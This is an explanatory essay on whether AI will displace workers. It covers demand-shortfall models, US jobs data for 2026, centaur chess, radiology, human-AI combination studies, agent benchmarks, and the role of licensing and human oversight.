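The model depends most on what happens to the money that workers no longer receive. In the example, 6 of each lost wage goes to the firm's owners and 4 to the AI supplier. In the basic model, none of this money is spent on the firms' products. MacDonell, a commentator quoted by Finviz, made the usual objection in response to a different essay about AI and falling demand, arguing that income from AI must go to somebody, who will probably spend or invest it, and that a central bank can cut interest rates if demand is weak.

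Falk and Tsoukalas do consider owners who spend some of their gains. In the example, owners would have to spend 8 for every 6 they saved to make up for the lost sales, which is impossible. But this calculation leaves out the 4 paid for the AI, which also becomes somebody's income. If the owners and the people paid by the AI supplier together spent 80 per cent of the 10 on the same firms, as the workers did, sales would not fall.

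The trap therefore occurs only if the money goes to people who spend less of it than workers did, or who spend it elsewhere. That could well happen, since rich people tend to save more of their income. But savings can also finance investment, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that companies' AI-related investment will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026.

The danger also requires that the displaced workers were important customers of the firms that dismissed them. AT&T's operators must have spent only a small part of their wages on telephone calls, so the company lost almost no sales by replacing them. The danger arises only if many industries automate together and displaced workers are slow to find new jobs. Falk and Tsoukalas think their focus on one sector makes the problem look smaller than it is, because layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all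 the others. They also concede that their measure of welfare ignores the lower prices that come with better AI, which let people buy more with the same money.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects to how Falk and Tsoukalas model it. In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, he points out that they treat a basic income as a fixed addition to spending, so it could not have affected firms' decisions. He argues that people with a secure income could afford to retrain, wait for a better job or start a business, and would therefore recover more of their lost wages, which does shrink the problem in the model. Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result does not cover every kind of basic income. Santens is right about the assumption, but his evidence doesn't show that a basic income would raise wage recovery. He cites a study of Alaska's annual payment to residents that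 found no effect on overall employment, which does not show that people who lose their jobs find better ones.

In *The Reverse Big Push*, the closest academic reply, Banerjee and Wang (2026) also accept that layoffs reduce other firms' sales, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. They model a region where law offices, design studios and similar firms all use AI already. Each firm can keep a full team of specialists to work with the AI, or let the AI do much of the team's work. A firm with a full team earns a better margin on each sale but pays the same wages however little it sells.

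Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 80 per cent of its sales revenue after paying for AI and has a payroll of 50, while an automated firm keeps 50 per cent and has a payroll of 10. With sales of 200, the firm with a team makes a profit of 110 and the automated firm makes 90. With sales of 100, the firm with a team makes 30 and the automated firm makes 40. If most firms keep their teams, local wages keep sales high and having a team is more profitable. If most automate, sales fall and automation becomes more profitable, although every firm earns less than before.

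In Banerjee and Wang's model, a region can end up either automated or with its teams still in place, whereas in Falk and Tsoukalas's model firms always automate. If firms always gain by automating, a permanent tax is necessary. Banerjee and Wang's firms need only temporary help, which automated firms could pay for, until enough teams are back to sustain one another. Spending falls in their model because the fees for AI leave the region, so the model is more convincing for a city that buys its AI from elsewhere than for the country where the AI companies spend their money.

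Neither model has been properly tested. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs together with falling profits, because a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that AI had not yet displaced workers on that scale, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

### American jobs in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI could push it to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The five years run until 2030, but unemployment had not begun to rise.

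Employers were laying off few people and hiring few. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 per cent of those on payrolls, a low rate by historical standards. In early November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was the lowest on record. But payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected growth of 90,000.

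Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3 per cent of all layoffs at September's rate. As Lichtenberg notes, the count covers only cuts that companies announced. It leaves out vacancies that employers never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway.

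Layoff announcements are an erratic measure of AI's effect on jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but 1,265 in October. That 97 per cent drop probably reflects which companies were cutting jobs and how they explained the cuts more than any change in AI's usefulness.

Goldman also estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month in the industries it affected. The bank sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August it still called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but in a late October memo it described them as spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

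Building data centres has also created work. Goldman estimates that employment in the construction trades involved has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff figure counts announcements and Goldman's estimates jobs above a trend. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished, and few people who lost jobs in fields such as graphic design will have moved into trades such as electrical work.

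A low unemployment rate shows that AI has not yet caused large net job losses across the economy, but it doesn't show who lost work to whom. A translator who loses all her clients and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and a graduate who gives up looking for work and returns to university doesn't count as unemployed. Many young workers in exposed occupations could therefore lose work or fail to find it without much effect on the national rate.

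The United States was also still far from universal use of AI. According to Census Bureau figures in Goldman's December report, 25 per cent of workplaces were using it and another 28 per cent expected to start within six months.

Goldman expects larger losses later. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers over the whole transition, with most of the disruption coming when the economy is weak. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. If AI follows the same pattern, its effects will be hard to separate from those of a recession.

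## Whether AI will go on needing a human user

The saying assumes that a person with AI does better work than AI alone. Without that advantage, a customer has no reason to pay for the person, however skilled they are with the tool.

### Tools that work alone and tools that need an expert

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor, the economist who counted the bank tellers, and James Manyika, a Google executive, divide tools into two groups. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, work without oversight, and their users need no skill in the task. Collaboration tools, such as chain saws and stethoscopes, are useful only to people who supply the expertise. The saying fits collaboration tools well, since a doctor with a stethoscope can examine patients better than a doctor without one, but the stethoscope can't examine anybody by itself.

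AI can be an automation tool or a collaboration tool, depending on how people design and use it. Autor and Manyika think full automation is much harder than collaboration, because an automation tool, such as a lift, has to work almost every time. A collaboration tool can make mistakes and still be useful, because an expert can correct them. In August 2025 they expected that AI would probably not be ready to take over whole expert jobs for most of the next decade.

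Their standard seems too strict for work that somebody can easily check before using it. A lift that fails can trap its passengers, but a client can throw away a bad AI-made logo and call a designer.

### When chess teams stopped needing people

Chess players have tried nearly every combination of person and machine and recorded the results. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Players came to call a team of person and machine a centaur.

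The best evidence for the saying comes from a 2005 tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, according to *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), a report by ChessBase, whose server hosted the event. Two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with up to 32 processors, did not get that far. Only one unattended machine reached the quarter-finals, and it lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker computer.

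Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, with some of the grandmasters in the event rated 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would lose almost every game. The final lasted only four games, so luck may have helped, but the pair had also finished a full point ahead of everyone else in both earlier stages.

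*Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a blog post for businesses, drew the saying's lesson from such teams and told readers that their next competitor was "not a machine, but a human who works better with a machine". By then this was probably no longer true in chess, at least for games lasting an hour or two.

The human advantage was already starting to look doubtful in 2007. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the sixth tournament of the series, although an entry run by the chess programmer Vasik Rajlich then won the final. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) compared moves from these tournaments with the choices of Stockfish 4, a newer and stronger chess program. The teams agreed with Stockfish more often than computers playing alone in the same years, and took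 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but their errors were slightly larger. Some of the computers had more thinking time, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the teams.

In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed ways a person could still improve on a chess program's play. A player could notice where two programs disagreed and make them look deeper, stop a program from wasting time on an obvious move, or prepare a trap for an opponent's program. Cowen cited an online discussion in which some players thought the best people had improved on the computer in 90-minute games around 2008 but no longer did. They thought people could still improve on it when they had a day for each move.

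Human skill went on mattering longest in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and think for days or weeks. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), the 32nd world championship final ended in 2022 with only one ordinary win in 120 games, not counting a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. The champion, Jon Edwards, spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and still drew it. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards explains that he used to win by researching positions the programs misjudged, until neural-network programs left very few of them. He expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade.

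The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that all ten wins followed the death of one of the players, a former world champion. Ten of the other players shared the title. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which promotes a database of correspondence games, says that players and programs still research openings together, which may be true, but that research didn't win anyone a game in this final.

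Nobody won a game in nearly three years, which suggests that players could no longer improve on their programs' moves in ways that mattered. The draws don't prove that a program would have done equally well alone, because no unattended program took part. Even choosing between programs no longer needs a person. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten AI players, switches between them when one gets stuck, and plays better than the original program alone.

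The best chess players were not necessarily the best at using computers. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments, and tournaments in which people chose and tuned a program that then played by itself. In ordinary chess, a rating one standard deviation higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In the other two kinds, chess ratings made almost no difference, but skill at working with the programs did. That skill was unrelated or even negatively related to chess skill. Draws rose from 39 per cent of ordinary games to 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of games between programs. If other work follows this pattern, the people who win work by using AI may be newcomers who were never especially good at the old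 job.

A player with a computer still beats a player without one, as the saying predicts, and by a wider margin than ever. But the computer now supplies nearly all of that advantage, so comparing users with non-users can't show whether the user still contributes.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

AI has so far not replaced radiologists. When Hinton made his forecast in 2016, he also said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He was largely right about the technology. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* describes systems that read some images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better. By early 2026 American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

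Yet the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9 per cent in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 vacancies, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

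One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. In *Messy Jobs*, a book quoted by Chicago Booth Review, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu add that many tasks in a job have to be done together, so automating one doesn't let an employer do without the worker. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists will work with AI.

Doctors have also ordered more scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging cheaper and faster. And Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would employ without that rule, so the growth in jobs doesn't prove that a radiologist with AI reads scans better than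 AI alone.

Langlotz repeated to Smithsonian magazine his prediction that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. There is little sign that this has happened. No published count compares the two groups' job losses, but thousands of radiologist jobs are vacant, so hospitals have little reason to dismiss a radiologist who reads scans without AI. The advantage of using AI may also be modest. The founder of Rad AI, whose software drafts the conclusions of radiologists' reports, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the software saves close to an hour a shift.

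Non-users may still become rare as hospitals build AI into the systems that all their doctors use but, as with teachers and computers, this could happen without anyone losing a job. Langlotz's prediction could be properly tested only if there were more radiologists than hospitals needed and employers had to choose between users and non-users.

### People, AI and both together

Langlotz thinks people will remain useful because they and AI make different mistakes. "A human plus a machine is better than either one alone," he says in Stanford University's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*. In an example he gave Smithsonian, AI finds 95 per cent of the nodules in lung scans and a radiologist finds 90 per cent, but the radiologist finds some that the AI misses.

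Suppose an AI finds 95 of the 100 nodules in a set of scans, and a radiologist catches 90 per cent of the five it misses. Together they could find 95 + 4.5 = 99.5. But if the radiologist also wrongly dismisses one in twenty of the AI's correct findings, they lose 4.75 and find 94.75, slightly fewer than the AI alone.

Let *p* be the share of nodules the AI finds, *q* the share of its misses that the radiologist catches, and *d* the share of its correct findings that the radiologist wrongly dismisses. The radiologist adds to the number found only if

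*d* < *q*(1 − *p*) / *p*

With *q* at 90 per cent, the limit for *d* is 4.7 per cent when the AI finds 95 per cent of nodules and 0.9 per cent when it finds 99 per cent. The limit falls because a better AI leaves the radiologist fewer misses to catch and more correct findings to wrongly reject. The formula leaves out false alarms, though a radiologist can also help by rejecting them.

Radiologists find it hard to know when to overrule AI. In an MIT experiment published in 2024, they read scans with CheXpert, an AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them. Its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Autor and Manyika explain that the doctors often overrode the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, since it couldn't explain its answer or take account of the patient's history.

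The same problem appeared in many other fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped where people were more accurate than the AI, but usually made the results worse where the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. Nearly all of these experiments used AI that is now obsolete, so their averages are weak evidence about current systems. But AI has become more accurate since then, so there are more tasks where adding a person may make the results worse.

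Two newer medical studies are less favourable to collaboration than they seem in Autor and Manyika's essay. One covered 2,133 written cases and found that combining doctors' diagnoses with those of five AI models gave better results than either group alone, because they made different mistakes. The researchers combined the diagnoses with a formula, so no doctor had to decide when to trust the AI, although the essay describes doctors reviewing the AI's suggestions. The study is good evidence that doctors know things the AI doesn't, but not that a doctor using AI will combine their own judgment with its answers well.

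The other study tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. As published, it compared AMIE working alone with primary-care doctors, in conversations with actors playing patients, and specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Autor and Manyika incorrectly describe this as a doctor using AMIE doing better than a doctor without it. Text chat with an actor is an unusual way for a doctor to work, and AMIE was a research prototype.

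A person who adds something to AI may replace several colleagues instead of one. Karim Lakhani, who used the saying as a title in 2023, gave a talk on field experiments in February 2026. According to Harvard University's *When AI Is Smart, When It Is Wrong* (2026), individuals with AI performed as well as traditional teams, although the AI still failed at judgement and at selecting among ideas. An employer acting on this result would need fewer people, like the insurer with its 100 reports.

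### What AI agents can do without a user

AI agents attempt whole pieces of work, so their results test more directly whether a customer needs an expert to operate AI. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

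An agent that fails at most projects can still take work from freelancers. Suppose a freelancer charges 500 for a project, an agent costs 20 to run, and the time the client spends checking the result is worth 50. A client who tries the agent first spends 70 on every project, plus 500 whenever the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate (%) | Average cost of trying the agent first | Cost of going straight to the freelancer |
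|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 558 | 500 |
| 14 | 500 | 500 |
| 41.3 | 364 | 500 |

At the agent's 2025 success rate, the client would do better to go straight to the freelancer, but at the 2026 rate, trying the agent first saves the client more than a quarter, and the agent completes four projects in ten without a freelancer. A freelancer who used AI to work faster would have to cut the price from 500 to about 170 for the client to skip the agent. The example applies only if the client can recognise good work, which is easier with a logo than with a legal opinion. The client still needs an expert when only an expert can judge the result.

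Work inside an organisation seems harder to hand over. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so replacing the human reviewer with another copy of the model would not have fixed these weaknesses.

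The two results are compatible. A freelance project usually comes with a written brief and ends with a file the client can accept or reject, whereas a researcher often has to work out which question is worth answering. Each successful freelance project also counts separately towards the score, while an employer who replaces a researcher with AI needs it to do nearly all of the researcher's tasks.

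Anthropic's engineers use AI and still have their jobs. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing, while the engineers increasingly directed and reviewed its work. This role may change. The company estimates, based on ratings by its own models, that the share of its AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

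### Competition first, direct displacement later

The saying could be right only for a while. On this view, AI at first needs a skilled user, and people who use it take work from people who don't. Later it doesn't need a skilled user, and customers stop paying for one.

In Marginal Revolution in 2013, Cowen described how a person might train to help a computer read medical scans and add value for thirteen years by correcting its mistakes. Improving on the computer would take longer each year, until the person added nothing.

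The table gives an invented example, in which the quality of work runs from 0 to 100.

| AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | User's lead over a non-user | User's lead over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 75 | 15 | 35 |
| 70 | 60 | 85 | 25 | 15 |
| 90 | 60 | 92 | 32 | 2 |
| 99 | 60 | 99 | 39 | 0 |

The user's lead over a non-user grows with each row, so a survey would give stronger support each time to the advice to learn AI. But a customer who can get AI without the person pays only for the person's lead over AI alone. If hiring a person costs as much as 10 points of quality are worth, the customer stops hiring between the second row and the third, even though the person still improves the work.

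American glass workers at first ran semi-automatic bottle machines, but that stage ended when automatic feeders arrived. Telephone operators never had a stage of using the technology that replaced them, and perhaps neither did freelance writers whose clients went straight to a chatbot.

A trade may also never reach the second stage, because people may move on to new tasks as AI takes over the old ones and so remain ahead of AI alone in the job as a whole. Radiologists have done so for ten years. The view would be useful as a forecast only if it included how long the first stage lasts, and that has varied widely in the cases so far. In fast chess games, people stopped adding much within about fifteen years of Deep Blue's victory, while in correspondence chess they kept contributing for roughly a decade longer.

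### Licensing, liability, trust and oversight

Even if AI alone did the work as well as a person with AI, the law might still require the person. Medicare's rule on scans does, and patients generally can't use approved image-reading software on their own. Rules like this protect licensed workers from direct displacement, but they don't fix how many an employer needs. If four radiologists each read 50 scans a day and AI let one check 200, the hospital could obey the rule with one radiologist. Such rules also don't protect translators or illustrators, who need no licence.

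Liability works in much the same way. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it is unclear how AI could be held responsible for a missed diagnosis, so a hospital has reason to want a doctor's signature. That could change if a supplier agreed to pay for its system's mistakes. An insurer would need to know how often the system was wrong and what each error cost, which is easier to estimate for a common scan than for a rare disease.

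Some customers will want a person whatever AI can do. "A computer can't hold a patient's hand when they're crying," the radiologist Tonie Reincke told Quiroz-Gutierrez. This argument is strong for Reincke's own speciality, which involves performing procedures on patients, but weaker for a doctor who reads scans in another building. Chess professionals still earn a living because spectators want to watch people play, even though a program on a phone can beat them. In both cases the customer is paying for a person, and it may not matter much whether that person uses AI.

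The need for oversight is the most serious objection to the idea that AI will stop needing experts. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. Where mistakes are rare but damaging, a person who catches one mistake in a thousand cases could be worth employing.

But a person who only watches a reliable machine gets worse at the work. Autor and Manyika give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew had to fly by hand with little recent practice. The aircraft was still flyable, but they stalled it and could not work out what was wrong. Radiologists can lose their vigilance too. Nina Kottler, an executive at a medical technology company, told Smithsonian magazine that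 somebody should talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 per cent of the results from a system that is 95 per cent accurate.

Oversight also depends on a supply of new experts. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, warns that AI may be taking over the routine work beginners used to learn from. An employer that needs experienced people to check AI could still save money by hiring fewer trainees and relying on other employers to train future experts. If every employer did this, they would eventually run short of people who can check AI. To avoid that, somebody would have to pay beginners to practise on work that AI could already do.
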